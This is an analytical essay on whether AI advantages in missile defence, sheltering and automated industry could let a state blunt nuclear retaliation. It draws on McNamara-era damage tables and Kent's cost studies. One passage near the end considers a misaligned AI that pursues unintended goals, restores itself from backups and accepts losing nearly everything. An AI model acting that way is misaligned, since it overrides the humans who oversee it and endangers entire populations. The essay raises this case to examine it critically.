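# Could AI-enabled damage limitation and rapid recovery blunt nuclear retaliation?

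## Nuclear retaliation and the argument that AI could blunt it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from some act, including a nuclear attack, by threatening it with nuclear weapons. If one side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, the victim would have nothing left to threaten with, and its arsenal might only invite the attack. Deterrence therefore depends on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. Assured destruction is strategists' term for the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. When two enemies both have this ability, the destruction is mutual, and neither can start a nuclear war without expecting unacceptable damage in return.

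Nuclear planners distinguish counterforce strikes, which aim at the enemy's weapons and command posts, from countervalue strikes, which aim at its cities, people and economy. A first strike meant to prevent retaliation has to be counterforce, but the retaliation can be countervalue, which is much easier. The attacker must find hundreds of hidden or hardened weapons and destroy them almost at once, while the victim needs only a few surviving weapons to hit cities, whose locations are fixed and known.

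A country needs very few surviving submarines to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on global risks. One ballistic missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single boat that escapes would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Britain keeps its whole deterrent at sea and puts about 40 warheads on each boat, enough for one on each of an enemy's 40 largest cities. These submarines are also very hard to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater without detecting each other first.

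A secure second strike limits what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States, whose economy is some 15 times larger than Russia's but which has little leverage over Moscow on matters that Russian leaders care about enough to risk nuclear war. A second strike best protects a state's own territory and the survival of its government. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable.

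### The arsenals and the end of treaty limits

Governments keep exact warhead numbers secret, and the most widely used public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally they have since updated, give these figures for 2026:

| Country | Deployed warheads | Reserve | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
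|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. The American figure includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. The few official numbers available are close to these. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, a figure that Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, consider slightly too high.

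China's arsenal is much smaller and is changing fastest. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has 620 warheads, including many made for missiles that are still entering service. They think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, although American officials have told them that submarines on patrol carry some. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the low 600s and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, so it has room to add warheads.

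No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, signed in 2010, covered the United States and Russia but not China. It held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The deployed figures in the table are higher partly because the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts all the weapons at bomber bases. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. FAS's *The Aftermath* recounts that in September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to them for one year after the treaty ended, without verification, and that President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea. He later turned the offer down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries without binding limits for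 the first time since the early 1970s, according to *After New START* (2026).

Diplomacy has not produced new limits on nuclear arsenals. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that Washington is not negotiating with Russia or China in any format. A state that came to fear losing its ability to retaliate would therefore be legally free to enlarge its arsenal.

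### Three ways to defeat a second strike

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and in the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways AI might help a state escape nuclear retaliation.

The most direct way to blunt retaliation is to destroy every enemy weapon before it can launch, which strategists call a splendid first strike. AI could help find the weapons, perhaps by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar to follow submarines, or by sorting through masses of satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to help more with this search than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do. He imagines dense constellations of radar and laser satellites that spot submarines at depths of up to 200 metres,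 and underwater drones that then track each one. The hiding side has cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, decoy trucks, and loudspeakers that play recordings of submarine noise. An attacker would also have to hit everything at about the same moment, using a plan that nobody can rehearse against the real targets.

Instead of attacking the weapons, an attacker might cut the links between them and the leaders who would order their use. The American command system has more than 150 parts, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible opening for AI and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions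 to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to set off retaliation if its leaders were killed. An attack on command links might therefore only delay retaliation, though the delay would give the attacker time to hunt for more weapons.

The remaining way to blunt retaliation is to intercept the missiles. A defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a land-based intercontinental missile, track it as it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads among decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that American defences could probably stop a lone missile but would fail against a barrage.

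### Making what arrives hurt less

Used alone, each of the three routes has to work almost perfectly. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would remain. Destroying nine-tenths of China's whole stockpile would leave about 60. The conventional conclusion is that such an attack fails, since either remaining force could wreck a modern country.

That conclusion assumes that a given number of warheads does a fixed amount of harm. The harm also depends on how many get through, where people are when the warheads explode, what the economy consists of and how quickly the survivors can rebuild it. A state can try to change all of these. Damage limitation is any measure that reduces the harm to one's own country in a nuclear war. It includes counterforce strikes, active defence (shooting down incoming weapons) and passive defence (sheltering, moving or hardening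 potential targets). The idea is old, but AI might add the labour to do it on a scale that no government has thought affordable, and factories that could rebuild themselves afterwards.

Specialists disagree about whether partial success is worth anything. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. The first, dominant among academics, holds that the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters, because if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal gets through, the result is devastation. On this view, efforts to reduce the arsenal are pointless and dangerous. The second school, whose view has long been US government policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. It also argues that an enemy who believes the United States can limit the damage will take American threats more seriously. Which school is right depends partly on how much damage leaders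 consider unacceptable, which Winter-Levy calls a political question more than a technical one.

The argument assumes that one nuclear-armed state, the AI leader, has a large lead in AI over another, the rival. Most writers cast the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the reasoning is the same for other pairs. "Residual retaliation" here means the warheads that the rival can still launch at the AI leader after any first strike. The argument starts from a given number of these warheads, large or small, and runs as follows.

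1. **Defences stop most of the residual retaliation.** They have to deal with bombers and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles, and with anything else that can carry a warhead.
2. **Shelters cut deaths from what arrives.** People who are underground, or far from the target, survive explosions that would have killed them at home or at work.
3. **Dispersed automated industry offers few worthwhile targets and regrows fast.** If robots and AI systems run production at many scattered sites, no short list of factories is worth a warhead each, and the sites that survive can build replacements for those that do not.
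4. **Climate, famine and electromagnetic pulse do not undo these gains.** Smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet and ruin harvests. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, and it can damage electronics and power grids far from any crater.
5. **The rival cannot restore the damage by building more or aiming differently.** It will see at least some of these preparations and has every reason to respond, with extra warheads or with new targets chosen to hinder reconstruction.
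6. **The remaining loss is one the AI leader would accept, and the rival believes this.** Some people will still die, perhaps very many. The leader's government must be willing to bear that for the sake of what it wants, and its willingness must be visible from the other capital.
7. **The rival then yields and does not launch early.** A government that sees its deterrent wasting away might give in. It might also use its weapons while they still count, or order them to fly on the first warning of an attack.

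If all seven hold, the AI leader can coerce a nuclear power. It could make demands that today would carry too high a risk of nuclear war, including demands over the rival's territory or the survival of its government. It would not have to fight if the rival expected to lose a war and expected the AI leader to survive one.

The premises differ in kind. Defences, shelters and dispersed industry can partly substitute for one another, so better shelters can compensate for interceptors that let more warheads through. They cannot substitute for Premise 4, because a failed harvest or power grid would harm even people who had escaped the warheads. Premise 5 involves an opponent who reacts. Premises 6 and 7 concern what two governments value and believe, so engineering alone cannot establish them.

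### Who holds the argument and who doubts it

More people support parts of the argument than the whole. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, comes closest on premises 1 and 5. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make interceptors cheap enough to destroy the missiles that survive a first strike, and that a lagging state that responded by building more silos might spend more on each one than the leader spent to defeat it. His case still depends on destroying most of the weapons first. Some commentators online go further and defend something like premise 3. They argue that an AI-run economy could spread out its hardware and restore lost systems from backups, so an AI that did not care about human deaths might accept losing nearly everything if what survived could rebuild unopposed. Others in the same debate object to premise 6, replying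 that a government that values its citizens is far easier to threaten.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they stress that a threatened state can respond with simple measures and does not need to match the leader's AI. They add that even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs. They allow that a very sudden jump in AI capability could change this assessment.

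Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think it is far from obvious that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, could disable a nuclear arsenal. They expect frightened states to harden their forces, delegate launch authority down the chain of command or build automatic systems. They also suggest that a weak state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no interceptor could prevent. If that threat were real, premises 4 and 5 would both be in doubt.

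*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects arguments on both sides of a related question, whether states would sabotage a rival's AI projects. One reason it lists for doubting that they would is that even artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI beyond human ability in every strategically important field, would have difficulty neutralising a nuclear arsenal, and dozens of warheads might remain. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. The seven premises describe something in between, a victory with losses the winner is willing to accept.

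Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, take seriously the possibility that an adversary's AI breakthroughs could stop the United States from responding to an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including designs that the country developed but never deployed. They think that with constant innovation the United States could probably always keep the ability to impose consequences that an aggressor would not accept, which directly contradicts premise 5. They concede that their proposal could set off a destabilising arms race.

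## How much damage is unacceptable

Premise 6 is that the AI leader would accept whatever losses its defences, shelters and dispersed industry could not prevent. Whether it would depends on what it regards as unacceptable damage, the level of loss that would deter a given leadership from a given act. Only the leaders concerned can decide how many deaths are too many, and their answer depends on what they hope to gain, so it cannot be derived from physicists' estimates of how many people a warhead would kill.

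Let B be what a leader expects to gain by acting instead of holding back, p the chance of retaliation as the leader sees it, and L the loss that retaliation would bring, measured by what the leader cares about. Roughly, the leader holds back if p × L is greater than B, so the threshold for unacceptable damage is B divided by p. A government that would give up a disputed island to save one city might risk several cities to save itself. For the same gain, a leader who sees a one-in-ten chance of retaliation could tolerate ten times the loss that would deter someone who is sure of it. Most leaders would probably give a possible catastrophe more weight than this formula implies, but it helps explain why Winter-Levy, in the 80,000 Hours interview, thinks unacceptable damage is very difficult to define in advance.

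### The American criteria

The best-known attempt to quantify unacceptable damage came from Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. In a top-secret memorandum to President Johnson in December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he took assured destruction to mean destroying the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies". He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required, but thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost about a quarter of its population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industry. He reasoned that any industrialised nation would find such losses intolerable.

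The memorandum includes estimates of what attacks of different sizes would do to Soviet cities. They assume one-megaton warheads, a Soviet population of 240 million and little protection against fallout.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
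| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

The first 100 warheads destroy half of Soviet industry, while the last 400 add one percentage point. The added damage shrinks because an attacker soon runs out of large cities. The ten largest Soviet cities held about 8 percent of the population and a quarter of the industry. The 200 largest held only about 30 percent of the population.

McNamara drew Johnson's attention to the row for 400 warheads. An attack of that size meets both parts of his criterion, and doubling it destroys only 3 percent more of Soviet industry. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* puts his 1964 requirement at 400 "equivalent megatons", a measure that adjusts for the blast effects of different weapons. Earlier official estimates were lower. Admiral Arleigh Burke thought in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, and General Maxwell Taylor thought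 in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), McNamara was telling the Senate by 1966 that the ability to detonate several hundred one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities would be "a completely adequate deterrent".

The criterion later became less demanding. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, described it in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. They wrote that American officials wanted to be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In their damage table, 100 one-megaton warheads kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rise to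 21 percent of the population and 72 percent of industry, which meets the criterion. Beyond that, additional warheads add much less damage relative to their cost. Enthoven and Smith called the standard a judgement that the Secretary of Defense had reached and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. This was an American judgement, and Soviet leaders had shown no visible sign of valuing their industry more since 1964. The criterion reflected how many weapons Americans thought were worth buying at least as much as it reflected what Moscow feared.

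In a 1963 internal comment on that year's missile plans, since published by the Office of the Historian, an official asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" The Pentagon wanted 1,200 Minuteman missiles, and the official saw little reason to prefer that to 950. If everything worked as expected, the larger force would kill 71 percent of the Soviet population instead of 68 percent. On pessimistic assumptions it would kill 30 percent instead of 25, but six worst cases would have to come true together, and the official put the chance of that at less than 2 percent. The Pentagon had also given a different reason each year for a force of about 2,000 missiles, citing counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963.

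McNamara applied a much lower threshold to his own country. According to Shapley's biography of him, *Promise and Power*, he privately decided during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that even one Soviet warhead on an American city would be unacceptable. The 1963 Pentagon paper described 30 million American casualties as unacceptably high, and little more than a year later McNamara was asking for the ability to kill 55 million Soviet citizens.

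These figures need not contradict one another. A planner who wants to deter an opponent he does not understand will choose a level of damage that would deter almost anyone, but a leader who faces the loss himself may be deterred by much less. The AI leader's government would be in the second position, so McNamara's criteria are closer to an upper limit on the damage it would accept than to a good estimate.

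### Lower thresholds in other countries

Britain had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it had to ask how little destruction would be enough. *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a study by the anti-nuclear campaign group Scottish CND, recounts that British military analysts first calculated that making the Soviet Union break down would take several hundred nuclear weapons, more than the Ministry of Defence ever sought to deploy. In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee set two lower standards, the destruction of five cities or of twenty, both including Moscow. The reasoning behind the five-city standard was that Britain could aim to weaken the Soviet Union relative to the United States rather than destroy it.

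British planners expected to fire their Polaris submarine missiles alongside American forces, but they wanted the Soviets to know that Britain could act alone. *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (Thin Pinstriped Line, 2025) explains that their test was whether Britain could do unacceptable damage to Moscow, a standard that became known as the Moscow criterion. In the 1970s Soviet missile defences cast doubt on Britain's ability to meet it, and the definition of unacceptable damage partly followed what the missiles could reach. Stoddart's *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'* examines the Chiefs of Staff's 1975–76 recommendation to retarget Polaris while Britain was still working on Chevaline, an upgrade to the missile. In 1978 the Duff-Mason report gave ministers several alternative standards, including one that left out Moscow and called for the destruction of Leningrad and about nine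 other cities.

David Owen, then Foreign Secretary, thought that a smaller strike would be enough to deter Moscow. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, disagreed. In a reply quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, he doubted that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" merely to inflict a modest strike. His point was about p as much as L, since a threat to do less damage may also be less believable when the country carrying it out would be destroyed for little effect. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, notes that the number and type of targets Britain needs to threaten have been more ambiguous since the Cold War.

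French strategists argued that France needed only to threaten the Soviet Union with more damage than conquering France was worth, which was much less than the damage needed to destroy the Soviet Union. They called this proportional deterrence. A 2003 Russian Defence Ministry paper contains a similar idea, using a term usually translated as "tailored damage". It means damage that the opponent subjectively finds unacceptable and that exceeds what it hopes to gain by force, so the level varies with the opponent and the conflict.

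China relied on small numbers more than any of them. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and it could not be sure any would survive a first strike. Its leaders apparently thought the possibility of a few warheads arriving was enough to deter an attack. The growth of China's arsenal to 620 warheads suggests that they have become less confident, though they may have other reasons to want a larger force.

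### Two cities or twenty

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, set a very low threshold for unacceptable damage. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1969, he argued that real political leaders would recognise in advance that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities would be a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. He still held this view in 1978, when, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*, he told an audience that think-tank analysts who set acceptable levels of loss were "inhuman".

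The most famous of those analysts was Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which ranged from 2 million dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn thought that anyone who treated all these outcomes as the end of the world would make worse decisions about how to avoid the worst ones.

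McNamara's 1964 memorandum projected that by 1970 the two largest American cities, evidently counted with their suburbs, would hold 21 million people, a tenth of the population, and an eighth of the country's industry. The twenty largest would hold 70 million people, a third of the population, and 44 percent of industry. Although a warhead would not kill everyone in the city it hit, losing twenty cities could approach the level of damage at which McNamara thought a society would cease to function, while losing two would fall far short of it.

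The assured-destruction school accepts that losing two cities is different from losing twenty, but denies that the difference would change a leader's decision. If no foreign-policy gain is worth two cities, a leader deterred by the prospect of losing twenty would also be deterred by the prospect of losing two. Nor could a leader count on losing only two, because that figure would be a forecast about defences never tried in a nuclear war. Such forecasts have had very wide margins. McNamara's *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* estimated that one kind of hypothetical Soviet attack in 1976 would kill 22 to 45 percent of the American population, a difference of roughly 50 million people between the low and high estimates.

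The other school replies that leaders cannot always choose to stay safe. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, by Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, warned that Soviet leaders might one day accept 10 million dead if they believed that waiting would lead to far more deaths. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* disputed the common view that ten hydrogen bombs were enough to deter anyone. It argued that the bombs first had to survive and get through, and that even a modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten of them "within tolerable limits". Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, similarly thinks that a leader who could destroy 295 of an enemy's 300 weapons would face a very different decision from one who had to expect all 300.

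American governments, including those McNamara served in, have mostly acted on this second view. One interviewee told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that McNamara always wanted some ability to limit damage to the United States and never interfered with the military's policy of aiming at Soviet forces. In his 1966 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara described three possible postures: settling for assured destruction, adding light protection against smaller, more likely attacks, or trying to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did. He rejected only the third, as very expensive and probably infeasible. He wrote that damage-limiting forces "cannot and need not work with near perfection".

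The two schools are partly arguing about different choices. Kahn was surely right that saving eighteen cities would matter enormously to a government already at war or convinced that war was coming. Bundy was considering a government that could still choose peace. The AI leader in the seven premises is closer to Bundy's case, because it can drop its demand and lose only what the demand would have brought. For premise 6 to hold, its government must value what it is demanding very highly or think retaliation unlikely.

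Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war when he blockaded Cuba in 1962, even though his own defence secretary thought that losing even one city would be too much. A leader might also believe that a rival was about to build an AI capable of destroying the leader's country. That would be much closer to the situation Wohlstetter and Rowen described, and the more the leader feared such an AI, the more damage they would accept to prevent it.

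### What automation might change

All these thresholds rest on the assumption that governments need their people. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and deterrence, prompted a discussion of what happens when they do not. One commenter proposed the AI mentioned earlier, which could restore itself from backups, and suggested that it might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. In reply, the essay's author described a perverse incentive for human governments. Once machines do the work, a government no longer depends on its civilians for its strength and may become more willing to risk them.

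The argument is easier to test if L is broken into parts. Leaders may value citizens for their own sake, and may also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers or fear them as voters and possible rebels. Leaders also value machines for their output, and they value their own lives and positions. Automation removes much of the need for workers and soldiers and makes some machines easier to replace, but it doesn't change how much leaders value citizens for their own sake. A backup restores a program but not the chips and power stations it runs on, so even the claim that machines are easier to replace depends on how much industry survives.

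The threshold for unacceptable damage would probably change least in a democracy. The essay's author doubts that a democratic United States would use AI-enabled weapons to overpower China unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. People who had lost their jobs to machines could still vote, and their own survival would be at stake. This protection might weaken over time if the government no longer relied on taxes from wages and became less responsive to the people who used to earn them. That change in the political system would probably take longer than building the factories.

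An autocrat may have fewer scruples to begin with, and automated police and soldiers would make the regime depend less on the population's loyalty. But autocrats also value things a warhead can reach, such as the capital, the ruling party's offices and the people who keep them in power. The Moscow criterion threatened the seat of Soviet government as well as a large city. An autocrat in a deep bunker with a fully automated state would be harder to threaten in this way. The essay's author worries less that such leaders would deliberately start a nuclear war than that they would take more risks, such as seizing resources or negotiating on the brink.

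The argument is strongest for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If such an AI cared only about the distant future, it might regard the loss of nearly everything as a temporary setback. The commenter's example still requires that the enemy lose everything, that the surviving fragment be able to rebuild by itself, and that no third country be left to interfere. Residual retaliation is possible only because the enemy has not lost everything. An AI that patient might also prefer to wait. A government that had lost control of the decision to such an AI would gain nothing from the AI's indifference to losses.

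Automation would raise the threshold of unacceptable damage most for the actors who care least about people, and least for a democracy such as the United States.

### Why neither side can know the other's threshold

Leaders may not know their own thresholds until they face the choice. McNamara was publicly identified with the nuclear strategists' cold calculations while he privately concluded that losing one city was too much. The threshold may also change when a new president or party secretary takes office, and the same leader may set it differently for Taiwan than for a trade dispute.

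Governments also have reasons to mislead each other, because a state that wants to resist nuclear threats gains by seeming indifferent to losses. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a gathering of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Nobody could tell from the speech whether he meant it or wanted American threats to look useless, and China's later caution with nuclear weapons fits either reading. Analysts can count some interceptors and shelter entrances in satellite images, but they cannot measure how much loss a president would accept. Governments also keep their own criteria secret. In the published version of McNamara's 1966 memorandum, censors have removed the level of damage that he believed would deter a Soviet attack.

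The same memorandum shows how much even a well-informed government has to guess. McNamara tried to assess Soviet forces as a very cautious Soviet planner might. On those assumptions, the Soviet missile force he examined would kill less than 10 percent of Americans after an American first strike. That could still mean close to 20 million people, far more than Bundy thought any leader would accept, but it was less than half of what Washington required of its own forces. McNamara did not know whether Moscow would be satisfied with that, and could only work out what Soviet planners might do if they were not.

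A rival would have even less evidence of how much damage a heavily automated state that leads in AI would accept, since no such state has ever been through a nuclear crisis, and it could easily guess wrong. If it believed that the leading state still could not bear to lose one city, it would refuse to yield, even if that state was prepared to lose twenty. It might instead conclude that automation had made the leading state indifferent to losses, and rush to build more warheads against a government that would never have dared to attack.

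## The arithmetic of limiting damage

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of the damage to the AI leader, D:

D = N × (1 − k) × h × (1 − s)

The residual retaliation contains N warheads, and the defences intercept a fraction k of them. One warhead would do harm h to an unprotected target, and protection prevents a fraction s of that harm.

Suppose the rival can launch 40 warheads and each would kill 300,000 people in an unprotected city. That toll per warhead is close to the average for the first 100 warheads in the American tables of the 1960s. With no defence, 12 million people die. If defences intercept 90 percent of the warheads, about four arrive and kill 1.2 million people. Shelters that save half of those people reduce the deaths to 600,000.

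Because the terms multiply, deaths also fall by 90 percent if a defence stops half the warheads and shelters save 80 percent of the people under the rest. The same shelters don't protect factories, so industry needs its own value of s. The formula treats h as fixed, although in McNamara's tables the first warheads do much more harm than the last.

An average of four arriving warheads is a poor guide to the chance that none arrives. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, that chance is k^N, where k is the probability of intercepting each warhead and N is the number of warheads.

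| Warheads launched | Fraction intercepted | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 400 | 99% | 4 | 1.8% |

At 90 percent interception, there is about a one-in-ten chance that seven or more warheads arrive. Raising the rate to 99 percent makes it likely that none arrive, but a rival could cancel that improvement by launching ten times as many warheads.

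### When one flaw defeats every layer

Designers hope to reach very high interception rates by layering their defences. Some interceptors attack missiles as they climb, others attack the warheads in space, and others attack them as they fall. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of what reaches it, and the layers fail independently, only 0.8 percent of the warheads get through. In an attack with 40 warheads, an average of 0.32 would get through, and there is a 73 percent chance that none would.

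If there is a one-in-ten chance that a single flaw disables all three layers, the average number of warheads arriving rises from 0.32 to about 4.3. That is close to the average for the 90 percent defence, but it combines a nine-in-ten chance that almost nothing gets through with a one-in-ten chance that all 40 warheads do. A fourth layer with the same flaw would lower the average only to 4.1. However well the system did in tests that missed the flaw, the leader would still face a one-in-ten chance of losing 12 million people.

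McNamara worried about such flaws in a draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1966). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy NIKE-X, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors. The same type of radar guided both the long-range and the short-range interceptors. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defence's own warheads, could blind the radars. Engineers also had to program the system in advance for every situation it might meet, and they could rehearse a large, sophisticated attack only in simulation.

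AI could search for hidden flaws much more thoroughly than the engineers of 1966 could, but it could also introduce new ones. If the same AI model designed the sensors, the interceptors and the simulations, one mistaken assumption about the rival's warheads could affect all three. Running more simulations would not reveal a decoy that the rival had kept secret.

### Kent's search for the cheapest mix

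Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, led the best-known attempt to estimate what limiting damage would cost. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (January 1964) compared four ways of protecting a projected U.S. population of 210 million in 1970. Civil defence meant shelters against fallout and, in some versions, blast. Missile defence used an early version of NIKE-X to protect cities, and bomber defence placed anti-aircraft missiles around the same cities. Counterforce meant firing Minuteman missiles at Soviet missile silos.

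Each option gave diminishing returns, so Kent's team looked for the combination that saved the most people or industry for a given sum. Kent recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), that they plotted survivors against spending for each option and measured the slope of each curve with a ruler. They then moved money between the options until the next dollar would save the same number of people whichever option they spent it on.

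They also assumed that Soviet planners knew where the defences were and would adapt. The planners would attack undefended cities until a defended one was worth the number of missiles needed to be sure of destroying it. For the same reason, they would send bombers against a city with only missile defences and missiles against a city with only bomber defences. Kent therefore put both kinds of defence in the same places, which added only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the missile defence.

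The table below shows the results for 400 reliable Soviet missiles aimed at cities, in addition to an attack on military targets. It leaves out counterforce.

| Total spending | What it buys | Population surviving | Industry surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No new protection | 30% | 37% |
| $5.8 billion | Fallout shelters for everyone | 52% | 37% |
| $15.1 billion | Shelters, and defences for 15 urban areas | 58% | 45% |
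| $23.2 billion | Shelters, and defences for 30 areas | 62% | 50% |
| $35.9 billion | Shelters, and defences for 60 areas | 66% | 57% |

Fallout shelters were by far the best value. They saved 22 percent of the population, while another $30 billion on active defences saved only 14 percent more. Blast shelters saved about as many people per dollar as missile defence, but Kent preferred missile defence because it also protected factories.

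Defending cities became so expensive at high survival rates that it made sense to destroy some missiles before launch. But such counterforce strikes could not reach missiles on submarines or at unknown locations. Keeping 60 percent of American industry intact cost $11 billion against 100 of these missiles and $27 billion against 250.

### The cost-exchange ratio

A defence that works today may fail if the attacker can afford to overwhelm it. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends on more offence. If the ratio is above 1, the attacker can add damage more cheaply than the defender can prevent it.

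Kent priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. Cancelling one more missile with defences at home cost $80 million if the aim was to save half of American industry, and $500 million if the aim was to save 80 percent. Those are ratios of about 3 to 1 and 20 to 1. Adding counterforce brought the ratios down, but by how much depended on how the Soviet Union arranged its missiles. If it put only one at each site, the ratios were:

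| Industry surviving | Population surviving | Ratio for the next dollar | Ratio for total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 62% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 69% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 75% | 3.0 | 4.3 |

With three missiles at each site, one American warhead could destroy several missiles, and the marginal cost ratio never rose above 0.9. Soviet planners could therefore make American protection two to three times as expensive by spreading their missiles out.

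Kent's written findings were less discouraging than their later reputation suggests. McNamara ordered a larger study from the armed services, which Kent's office summarised in September 1964 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*. This version added submarine hunting and long-range fighters. It concluded that the United States could keep "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost. It estimated that 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive Soviet retaliation if the Soviet Union spent about $10 billion on doing damage and the United States spent about the same on preventing it.

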